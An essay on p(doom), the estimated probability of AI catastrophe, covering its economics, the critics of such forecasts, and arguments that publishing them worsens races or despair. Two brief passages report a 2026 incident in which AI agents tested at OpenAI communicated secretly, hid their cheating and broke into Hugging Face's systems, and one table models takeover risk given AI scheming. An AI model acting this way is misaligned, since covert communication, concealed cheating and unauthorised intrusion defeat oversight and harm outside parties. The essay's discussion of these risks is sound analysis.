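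The host of Doom Debates, an interview programme about AI risk, asks all his guests for their p(doom). He says that more than a third of them don't accept a range of 10% to 90%. Some object to giving a probability at all, and others give a figure such as 0.1%. He agrees that arguing over 30% or 70% would waste time if everyone's answer fell within that range. He found a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball much easier to follow once Tegmark had answered above 90% and Ball below 0.1%. He thinks this gap largely explains why they favoured different policies.

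People who agree to appear on the programme Doom Debates aren't a representative sample, but the AI Impacts survey found a similar spread among researchers. Asking for a number is a quick way to find out where a researcher stands.

### From a probability to a budget

Economists can turn a probability into a sum of money. US government agencies use a value of around $10 million per "statistical life" when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. This isn't the price of any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies that value to a 1% chance of death from AI:

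1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person.

The United States produces about $85,000 per person a year, so the $100,000, spread over 20 years, comes to about 6% of gross domestic product (GDP) annually. Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3% and led Americans to give up about 4% of GDP. His calculation counts only people alive today, so a government can accept it without deciding what it owes to future generations.

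But $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk, and nobody knows how much of the risk money can remove. In Jones's main scenario, a 1% risk arrives after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of it, and each full year's worth of GDP halves whatever remains of that half. If a country spends n years' worth of GDP, the remaining risk is

0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)ⁿ.

Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If spending can eliminate only a fifth of the risk, the best share is 5.9%. Across 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, the best share averaged 8.1% and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the remaining third it was almost always zero, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it.

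These shares are hard to reconcile with the $100,000 sum. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 a year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. At $10 million per life, lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000. The model seems to measure the value of a life in years of consumption but the cost of safety in ten-year periods, which would make safety appear about ten times too cheap.

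Without that mismatch, the main scenario gives a different result. The first 1% of a year's GDP costs $850 per person and buys about $350 worth of safety, so the spending isn't justified. If the risk were 10% instead of 1%, the same $850 would buy about $3,500 worth. The break-even point is a risk of roughly 2.5%. On these assumptions, a government's decision depends as much on how effective the spending is as on whether it believes the optimists or the pessimists. If safety research cost a tenth as much for the same effect, the first dollars would be well worth spending even at a risk of 1%. Early spending may well be that effective, because the world currently spends almost nothing on AI safety.

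Growiec and Prettner (2025) make that last point in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They calculate that even on the very low estimates of Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who dismisses most talk of AI doom, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the danger. However, they assume that the payment would guarantee a good outcome, which no real safety programme can do.

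The same kind of reasoning can also favour taking the risk. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones weighed faster economic growth from AI against the chance of extinction. *What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), reports his surprise that if AI also halved death rates, the extinction risk people should be willing to accept would jump from 4% to 25% or more. Someone who expects AI to double her lifespan could hear a p(doom) of 20% and still want to go ahead.

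Governments don't necessarily spend as much as such calculations would justify. Chevalier looked at asteroid defence, where scientists know the probabilities fairly well and most Americans support spending. Congress told NASA to find dangerous asteroids in 2005, but serious work on deflecting one began only in 2015. NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid in 2022. From the cost of the programme and a rough guess at how much it reduced the risk, Chevalier estimates that the United States acted as if an American life were worth about $0.75 million, a tenth of the value Jones uses for someone ten years from now. She suggests that countries may hold back because others would benefit from their spending without paying. She adds that the public can hardly judge whether the government is spending enough on AI risk when the probability itself is subjective.

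### Forecasts inside companies and governments

Some organisations may already be using AI forecasts. In an EA Forum reply to a critic of grants for forecasting, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute claimed that its work had informed AI companies' policies for handling more capable models and that it had advised senior US national security officials. The institute keeps most of the details confidential and has shared its case studies mainly with its funders, so outsiders can't check whether its work changed or improved any decisions.

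The institute makes a smaller, checkable claim that its forecasts helped to inspire Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder, to issue a public call for better tests of AI abilities. The call cites the institute's 2022 tournament, whose forecasters had predicted that AI systems would soon reach the top scores on most existing tests.

The confidential work was mostly about nearer-term dangers, such as how much AI helps people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and about how much particular safeguards would help. The institute's chief executive thinks the most useful forecasts for decision-makers are those of what would happen if a policy were adopted. So even if all the institute's claims are true, they support publishing that kind of forecast more than publishing p(doom).

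### Whether forecasters have a reason to exaggerate

If warnings work by alarming people, anyone who wants action has a reason to publish a higher probability of catastrophe than they believe. Tim Tyler made this complaint in a 2010 LessWrong comment, one of the earliest recorded uses of the term p(doom). He advised people who wanted to know the figure not to ask an organisation that was raising money to save the world.

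A forecaster can exaggerate without quite lying. Schubert observes that saying "there will be a disaster unless we act" may have little effect, because everyone knows that somebody will act. A flat prediction of disaster is more frightening, so a campaigner may present her forecast for a world without precautions as her forecast for the real one.

Jonas even raised the possibility of halting an ecological crisis with a "noble lie", Plato's term for a falsehood that rulers tell for the public good. Dinneen argues that Jonas mentioned lies and tyranny as frightening prospects themselves, to persuade people to change course while they still had a choice. Jonas's method doesn't require exaggerating the odds of disaster either. The disasters he wanted people to imagine only had to be possible, because they were meant to show people what they stood to lose.

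Jones makes a similar point about money. He told Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, that nobody has to believe in a 90% risk to want to act and that 1% is enough to justify economically large measures. If he is right, a forecaster who believes the risk is 5% has little to gain by publishing 50%. But she has more reason to exaggerate if her honest figure is slightly too low to justify spending. In the corrected version of Jones's main scenario, a 1% risk doesn't justify any spending and a 3% risk does, so a forecaster who believes 1% but wants the spending could get it by publishing 3%.

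A forecaster who inflated her p(doom), her estimated probability of AI catastrophe, would risk her credibility. But nobody can check a p(doom) against the outcome, so this risk deters most effectively those forecasters who also publish predictions about the next year or two. Not every worried expert inflates the number. Hinton published a figure far below his own impression of the danger.

A forecaster can also be both alarming and honest by publishing a conditional forecast next to her unconditional one. Nobody can then accuse her of hiding the lower number.

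## The case against letting the numbers guide decisions

A forecaster can be honest about her p(doom) and still have no good basis for it. Some critics think no forecaster has a good basis and that governments should ignore the figures. Others think the danger is enormous but that exchanging probability estimates is a poor way to discuss it.

### No past cases and no theory

Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor made the sceptical case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They reissued the essay with a new preface in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in autumn 2026. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for evidence. They want policymakers to ask the same of p(doom) estimates, and they consider what evidence a forecaster could offer.

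A forecaster might support an estimate with records of similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. It matters more in politics, where a Greek exit from the euro could have counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction by AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

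A forecaster might calculate a risk from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can estimate how often a huge one occurs. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable theory. Some researchers estimate how much computing AGI would need by assuming it needs as much as a human brain. Even if they are right, their estimate doesn't show whether people could control AGI.

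Harford describes a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, that resembles the asteroid method. AI systems forecast disasters caused by AI, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of the largest disaster below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. People will be able to check the forecasts of small disasters and may learn something about the large ones. But the asteroid method works because the same physics governs small and large impacts. Nobody knows whether an AI system that causes a billion pounds of damage would go wrong for the same reasons as one that kills everyone.

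Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster has only her own judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer, such as the idea that an AI system might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

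### Whether a track record would help

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's accurate record isn't enough reason to trust a number she can't explain. They say that someone who is good at predicting elections wouldn't persuade anyone that aliens were about to land. They also doubt that anyone could detect a forecaster who habitually exaggerates small risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. They calculate that to be 95% sure of seeing the honest forecaster score better, people would need about a trillion forecasts from each under the Brier score, or about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, another common scoring rule.

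The calculation makes the task look harder than it is, because it has the two forecasters answer different questions, and either may get an easier set. In a tournament everyone answers the same questions, so most of the luck cancels out. With the other assumptions unchanged, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough, or about 1,000 if the organisers asked only about events with less than a 1% chance of happening. A simpler check needs only about 300. If someone correctly gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, about three should happen, and there is only a 5% chance that none will.

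People could therefore identify a forecaster who habitually exaggerates. But the 300 events would be things like bank failures and dam collapses, and a forecaster who predicts those well may still be wrong about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the published figures are too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting, and a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to AI safety. They add that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts 0% on something that then happens, which pushes unsure forecasters towards the top of their range.

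That last point is weaker than the others. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. She gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, but that is also the correct probability given what she knows. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasters may have reasons to underestimate the risk too, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict others.

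### What a government owes the people it restricts

That burden of proof comes from the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. Suppose a government bans companies from publishing AI models that anyone can download and modify. The ban would badly hurt some companies and researchers without affecting others. Narayanan and Kapoor think the government owes an explanation to those it hurts, and that a forecaster's 10% estimate of catastrophe counts as one only if the forecaster can explain how they got the number.

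The principle can also count against the companies. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who is sceptical of the forecasts, says in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that the people who carry most of the risk aren't the ones making the decisions. Someone who thinks a company is endangering her life can fairly ask it for an explanation too.

A government can also justify a rule without mentioning p(doom). In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two long-standing critics of environmental doom-saying recommend studying the particular ways AI could cause a disaster. They doubt that AI systems have wills of their own, but they take seriously a 2026 incident in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI communicated secretly, covered up their cheating and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A legislator can point to that incident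 to explain a testing rule, and people who disagree about extinction can still support the rule.

The same article also criticises the focus on extinction. A 2025 study by the RAND Corporation ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world doesn't have enough usable warheads to kill everyone. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, and a government would want to prevent it whether or not it counted towards anyone's p(doom).

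Numbers can also mislead the officials who hear them. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she described herself as an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower. They conclude that experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, and that policymakers come away from those numbers with only a vague sense of fear.

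Their position is narrower than their criticism may suggest. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, and they think companies may find forecasts of extinction useful. They would let governments use forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, because forecasters can build a relevant track record on those. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone or ask them to stop publishing, and Narayanan advises the LEAP panel.

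Narayanan and Kapoor don't want governments to ignore the danger either. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan called existential threats a valid worry and said he was glad that people were researching them. In a follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, he and Kapoor agree that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. They cite a 2019 report, published before Covid-19, which estimated that preparing for a pandemic would cost $1–2 per person per year in most countries. Governments never carried out most of what expert panels had recommended since 2009, so even a number with better evidence behind it than p(doom) evidently doesn't guarantee action.

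### Deciding without a reliable number

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase existential risk. Several readers of *AI as Normal Technology* objected that this is a forecast too. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would raise it. The Metaculus employee who defended numerical forecasts makes the same objection in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* and asks how much the risk would rise.

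In a longer paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, meaning one that people can keep under control, like electricity. This claim doesn't cover what the measures would do if AI turns out not to be one. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that reduce uncertainty, make society more resilient, and would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. One reader asked whether a policy shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high.

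A government acts on some estimate of the risk even if it never writes one down. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The rule is worth adopting if that chance is above 0.2%. A government that accepts those figures but rejects the rule is acting as if the chance were below 0.2%.

Another reader used the alien example to reply that if humanity learned aliens would arrive in 20 years, governments would have good reason to prepare, even though past cases and theory would be little help in predicting what the aliens would do. Governments also plan for nuclear war, which is similarly hard to forecast. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* cites the analyst James Acton, who compares forecasting the next use of nuclear weapons to predicting a modern American election using only results from before 1804.

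Narayanan and Kapoor worry that enormous stakes can make almost any probability seem decisive. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* replies that 1% is an ordinary probability, roughly the share of Americans who are in jail or prison at any time. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that a 1% chance of building, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to justify research and precautions. But these replies help only if the risk is around 1%, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can tell 1% from 0.01%.

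Some people who accept the numbers think their exact value rarely matters. A commenter on Hanania's article argues that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for very similar policies, because both are far too high. *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that precision beyond the nearest factor of ten isn't very important. A reader of the newsletter by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, suggests finding the probabilities at which a decision would change, then asking only whether the risk is above or below them.

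That is a sensible procedure, but 2% and 17% may fall on different sides of the threshold. In the corrected version of Jones's main scenario, for example, safety spending would be justified at 17% but not at 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is most serious near such a threshold, because the government's decision would depend on a difference that nobody can measure.

### Objections from people who fear the worst

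Yudkowsky is among the most pessimistic people in the debate, but he still wishes people would stop asking for p(doom). *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a LessWrong post, reproduces his complaint that he spent two decades telling people to stop swapping made-up AGI arrival dates at parties, only for them to start swapping p(doom) instead.

He gives five reasons. First, a useful forecast would show how the danger depends on what people do. Second, two people with the same number may have completely different ideas of what will happen. Third, forcing a vague intuition into a number may distort the intuition. Fourth, most people have never practised stating probabilities and comparing them with results, so their numbers mean little. Finally, people treat the number as a "weird astrological sign", which makes it harder to think calmly about the questions it should be based on.

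His point about intuitions involves log-odds, a scale on which equal steps multiply the odds by equal amounts. A fall from 99.9% to 99% is about as large on this scale as a fall from 91% to 50%, because each cuts the odds of doom to about a tenth. A very pessimistic researcher could therefore believe she had made great progress but have to report a change of less than one percentage point. One LessWrong user blamed the fashion for p(doom) on an earlier post in which Yudkowsky discussed humanity's chances in log-odds. Yudkowsky answered that the post was about improving the chances and never gave an absolute number. Journalists still attribute a number to him, and *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists him at above 95%.

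Forecasters can deal with some of these objections by publishing conditional forecasts, as in the treaty example, and explaining their reasons alongside the number. Superforecasters also have practice that most people lack. The "astrological sign" problem is harder to fix, because it depends on how everyone else uses the number. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King similarly complains that the term has become a badge for people worried about AI, and that opponents can dismiss them all as "doomers" as soon as one of them argues badly.

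King also thinks the number persuades few people. Most people aren't used to hearing explicit probabilities, and when one accompanies a strange claim about AI, they tend to reject both. He points out that campaigners convinced the public of the dangers of nuclear war and climate change without centring their argument on probabilities. He would simply say that companies are gambling with people's lives on an unproven technology. A commenter objected that sceptics will answer that every technology is risky and people are still alive. It is hard to explain why AI is different without saying how much riskier it is.

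Some researchers decline to give a number. When an interviewer asked Nanda for his, he replied that he was "not particularly confident" in his answer and that asking for offhand figures makes them seem more important than they are. On another occasion he gave the estimate of at least 10% quoted earlier. Refusing keeps a number out of the headlines, but the public then doesn't know whether a safety researcher at a leading company thinks the risk is 0.1% or 50%.

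### Asking for a policy instead

Yudkowsky would rather ask people, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" than ask for a probability. Someone who considers the danger imaginary can answer "none". One commenter on the LessWrong post said that if AGI requires far larger models, the answer is a permanent worldwide halt enforced by China and the United States. If anyone can build AGI for less than $50 million, he thinks perhaps no policy would be enough. Readers can tell from his answer what he thinks the danger depends on, which they couldn't learn from a figure of 80%.

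Talking about policies can also uncover agreement. Another commenter described a stalled argument about the value of free speech. When he suggested specific rules for social media, both sides quickly agreed.

Other commenters found Yudkowsky's question almost as troublesome as p(doom). He doesn't specify whose policy he means, and a treaty, an American regulation and a secret agreement among the heads of the top AI companies would have very different chances of working. He also asks for a single policy, when several measures might succeed together even though each would fail alone. Someone replied that such a package counts as one policy. That solves the problem of combining measures, but several different packages might each work, in which case none of them is necessary.

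The hardest objection is that no policy prevents extinction with certainty. A treaty that lowers the risk to 10% might seem sufficient to one person and reckless to another, so judging whether a policy is sufficient still requires a probability. One commenter remembered Yudkowsky saying that he would accept any solution that lowered the risk to 50% or less, but couldn't find the source. Others suggested aiming for a risk no higher than that of nuclear war, or for a world in which preventing extinction by AI is no longer the top priority.

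A defender of Yudkowsky's question found this pedantic, because someone who asks how to fix a door wants to hear about the broken hinge, not the probability that a new one will work. The critic replied that the future is much harder to predict than a door repair. Nobody in 1920, the critic argued, could have named the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France within 50 years, but people could have discussed which policies would make peace more likely. That version of the question seems better, because people still have to explain how a policy would work but don't have to promise that it will.

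### Estimates with the conditions left in

One participant in the LessWrong discussion defended asking for the probability of an AI takeover, a more specific event than "doom". He thought people working to prevent a takeover should have a rough estimate of how likely it is. But he found it more useful to estimate the probability given particular facts about the AI system and particular safeguards. For example, he asked how likely a takeover would be if AI systems schemed, or secretly worked against their developers, and the leading company were three years ahead of its rivals.

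Invented numbers show why this helps. A researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that AI systems will scheme, and gives these probabilities of a takeover:

| | Close race between companies | Leader three years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems scheme | 50% | 30% |
| They don't scheme | 5% | 2% |

In a close race, her overall estimate is

0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%.

It would be about 13% with a three-year lead, and 14% if the race stayed close but better training halved the chance of scheming to 20%. The two improvements would help about equally, so she should work on whichever is easier to achieve.

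Such estimates are still judgements, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objections apply to every estimate in the table. People can also quote the estimates without their conditions. One commenter disliked the question of how likely doom would be if companies built superintelligence soon with present methods, because he expects the methods to change by then. Someone would repeat the answer as a forecast of what will happen.

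A reader of the sceptics' essay also pointed out that to find out how much a precaution helps, a forecaster needs to know what would happen without it. Climate scientists can compare a policy with business as usual, but nobody knows what AI development without safety work would look like, because AI companies already try to make their products controllable to satisfy customers. A government can partly avoid this problem by comparing two policies it might adopt, such as one testing rule and a stricter one.

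### Are the warnings marketing?

Some people dismiss the numbers because they think AI companies profit from them. They reason that a technology that could kill everyone must be extremely powerful, which makes it attractive to investors. Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", a few weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion. Véliz told The Irish Times that for some people such warnings "might be a marketing strategy, at least in part".

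Shendruk calls it a safe bet that someone benefits when AI insiders talk about extinction. She thinks such talk also distracts people from present harms and from who profits from them. One public database lists more than 1,600 incidents, including one in which scammers used fake videos of the Canadian prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman.

Other people, according to Breakthrough Journal, suspect almost the opposite: that the companies are calling for a slowdown as an excuse to cut their enormous spending. Companies might want both to impress investors and to save money, but if one motive or the other can explain every warning, the warnings themselves aren't evidence of either.

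Internal documents that planned the warnings as publicity would be good evidence for the marketing charge, as would proof that executives privately think the risk is much lower than they say publicly. The charge would also be stronger if employees who own shares gave higher figures than similar researchers without shares, or if their figures rose whenever the company needed money. Véliz offers marketing as a possibility, and Shendruk infers a motive from who stands to gain, which is much weaker evidence.

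Some evidence counts against the claim that people in AI exaggerate the danger to sell a product. Hinton left Google in 2023, partly because of his age, and has kept warning about AI since. Researchers outside the leading companies also gave substantial estimates of the risk in the AI Impacts survey. Coxon accused executives of sounding calmer in public than in private, the opposite of what one would expect if they were exaggerating for sales.

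Narayanan and Kapoor reject the charge that the warnings are marketing, although it would help their case against p(doom), and their follow-up essay describes the warnings as sincere but wrong. They say safety researchers rushed to support Coxon so unanimously that many people assumed the researchers had coordinated, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't think they did. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* dismisses the probabilities as "spitballing" but cautions readers against treating every warning as a scare tactic. It quotes Marcus, who thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon but finds his account of the companies plausible and disturbing.

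A company can profit from a warning that its staff sincerely believe, and a warning can be correct even if the person giving it owns shares. Proof that a company planned its warnings as marketing would be a good reason to discount its figures, but not the estimates of researchers who have nothing to sell.

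## The case that public pessimism makes things worse

A researcher with no financial motive and good reasons for her estimate of the risk from AI may still do harm by publishing it. Her listeners may give up. Companies and governments may hurry to build the technology before their rivals do. Her warning may also become part of the text from which AI systems learn how to behave. The evidence for these dangers varies widely, and someone can take one of them seriously while dismissing the others.

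### Giving up

In April 2022, a self-described optimist about AI complained on LessWrong that pessimists were making it harder to get anything done. *Reflections on My Own Missing Mood* starts from "crisis fatigue", the idea that people hear about so many crises that they have to choose which to think about. They can ignore a crisis that is unlikely or wouldn't do much damage, and have to ignore one that nobody can prevent. The optimist therefore advises campaigners to give the impression that the probability of doom is above 5% if nobody acts and below 95% if people do. Otherwise, people might as well work on another crisis or enjoy the time they have left.

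These thresholds are a poor guide to what is worth doing, though they may describe what catches people's attention. The value of acting depends on the gap between the two probabilities. Suppose action would cut the risk of extinction from 99% to 96%. With about 8 billion people alive, that would save 240 million lives on average, yet it fails the test. Cutting the risk from 6% to 5.9% passes the test but would save 8 million. The optimist seems to agree, ending the post with the claim that a fraction of a percentage point could be worth trillions of lives once future people count.

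Few of the famous forecasts are above 95%. Someone who publishes a forecast of 97% may have reached it only because she expects governments not to act. In that case, she could also publish her estimate of the risk if they did act, which would keep listeners from giving up for no reason. If she thinks the risk would still be 97%, she can't offer that reassurance. The optimist wants her to be truthful and admits to not knowing what else to tell her.

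Yudkowsky was in roughly that position. Three weeks earlier, on 1 April, he had published a post called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve, or even try very hard to solve, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend (the alignment problem). Since he thought survival was out of reach, he suggested helping humanity to "die with slightly more dignity".

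He called the idea of abandoning a hopeless fight ridiculous. He measured dignity in log-odds of survival, so people could earn it only by making survival more likely. He told readers to speak plainly about how bad things were, and not to base a plan on a comfortable assumption just because everyone would die if it were false. He thought such plans took people away from work that might help if humanity had unexpected luck.

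Extreme pessimism can reduce effort. A project that doubles the odds of survival earns the same "dignity" on Yudkowsky's scale whatever the starting point, but it raises a 50% chance of survival to 67% and a 0.1% chance only to about 0.2%. Yudkowsky wrote that he had fought hardest when he thought the chance was around 50%, and that he was now taking some time off and trying a little less hard. Pessimism wasn't the only reason, since he had also partly burned himself out.

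*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* presents Yudkowsky's advice as a remedy for paralysis. People who think that nothing they do has a decent chance of saving humanity often do nothing, when they could do whatever has the best chance. Dignity gives them a goal they can reach. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepts the aim of raising the log-odds of survival but finds the phrase "death with dignity" "demotivating and depressing". He prefers the attitude of a player of the card game Magic who knows she will probably lose but keeps looking for a way to win until the game is over.

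Other readers had mixed reactions to the post. One commenter said that adopting dignity as a goal was emotionally the same as giving up. Another wrote that the post had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, because the experts evidently had no idea what to do. A third made the same decision, and a fourth planned to set aside four days to think about the problem. The post moved some readers to act, or at least to say they would. The comments can't show which reaction was more common, because readers who had given up on AI safety had little reason to comment.

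Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), kept operating and announced in 2024 that policy and communications would probably take priority over its research. Yudkowsky had also become somewhat less pessimistic about whether humanity could agree not to build dangerous AI. He changed his mind when people began to take AI risk much more seriously in early 2023, according to *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink* (Häggström, 2024).

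Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, at first thought Yudkowsky should show more humility, because such gloom from the founder of the field could demoralise the people working in it. He now approves of Yudkowsky's frankness. If alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky thinks, a false consensus that it is easier could lead a company to release a system that seemed safe in the laboratory but wasn't. Häggström also expects researchers to keep working on alignment even if the prospects look bad, because they find the problem so interesting. A commenter under *Reflections on My Own Missing Mood* argued that persuading a researcher that her approach is hopeless frees her to find a better one, but admitted that a few researchers might quit and that pessimists might lead people to abandon ideas that were wrong but useful.

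### Hurrying to get there first

Häggström worries more about pessimism about cooperation than about pessimism about alignment. Believing that alignment is hard doesn't make it much harder, but a company or country that expects its rivals to go ahead has less reason to hold back. Some forecasts could encourage that expectation, because a minister who hears that AI may soon be able to kill everyone also learns that it may soon be powerful enough to decide a war, and that a hostile country may get it first.

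Two LessWrong users disagreed about whether to prove that existing methods could lead to AGI. One wanted everyone to know that they could, and to see the danger, because otherwise someone would always try what others had decided not to. The other replied that a proof would only speed up the people trying to build AGI.

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. It also explored ways to describe AI development that would encourage countries to collaborate. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) points out that belief in a race may lead to corner-cutting whether or not the race is real. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the United States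 and China are not in an AI race and that such a race isn't worth running, though the White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race".

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that people who warned that AGI was imminent accelerated the AI development they wanted to slow. Because they seemed independent of the AI companies, he says, their warnings gave those companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. His example is Amodei's refusal to let the US government use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for drones with no human in the loop. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, rejected these limits and signed a contract with OpenAI.

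Marcus says only that Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype". He doesn't name an official who acted on a particular forecast, and the companies were also promoting their products. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* offers another explanation, that technology companies used competition with China to fend off regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind China. That was five years before p(doom) spread beyond its original community, so politicians would probably have heard about a race even if it hadn't spread. The later warnings could still have made them take the race more seriously.

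Marcus also thought the forecasts were wrong. In the summer of 2025 he could hardly find a field in which language models acted without human help. A year later, models that OpenAI was testing hacked the company Hugging Face on their own, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. His main charge could hold even if the forecasts were right, because an accurate forecast can also encourage a race. But it does depend on the forecasts being about the near future, because a p(doom) with no date gives a government less reason to hurry than a prediction that AGI will arrive in two years.

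Coxon wrote in his resignation post that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first". In his words, "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". On this account, their fear of AI leads them to race only because they also distrust everyone else who might build it.

Coxon was a departing critic, and other employees who fear AI have asked for restraint. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 staff at AI companies called on the US government to support an international effort to find ways of pacing automated AI development. An international agreement to pace development would also restrain their employers' rivals.

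*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed worse. If so, publishing a higher risk estimate might not stop them. An experiment on a simplified race gives this idea some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people and had both choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Safe development moved a player forward one step. Unsafe development moved the player one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate payoff, but added to the risk of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

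The researchers expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players often chose unsafe development even at 90%. In an unplanned analysis of 338 participants, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices, but this result was less robust.

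If AI companies behave like these players, news that a rival is cutting corners may affect them more than a rise in p(doom) from 60% to 90%. However, each player risked only their own winnings. A company that lost control of a superintelligence could kill the people at rival companies as well as its own, so all the companies would have a reason to prevent that.

### Whether the distrust is justified

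If distrust keeps the race going, much depends on whether the companies and countries involved could agree to stop. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, suspects that an agreement would be easier to reach than most people assume. She points out that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all run AI companies and all say that AI poses a huge risk. They are rich, clever and powerful, and one of them has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiating alliances. If they decided together to pause, she thinks they could probably win over the other people they needed and work out how to check that everyone complied.

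One of those people is the leader of China. Grace asks what exactly the difficulty is. He might not talk to them, or he might build AI however dangerous it was to his own country, but she wants people who claim either to explain why they believe it.

One objection to a pause is that other developers would carry on. In "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky predicted that if DeepMind and Anthropic backed off, researchers at Facebook would destroy the world about a year later. None of Grace's four executives runs Meta, which owns Facebook. Commenters on LessWrong feared that public pressure would mainly restrain companies that cared about safety, and that American regulation could let China win the race with a particularly unsafe AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a government can sometimes stop companies from competing recklessly, but that this is much harder between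 countries, which have no common regulator.

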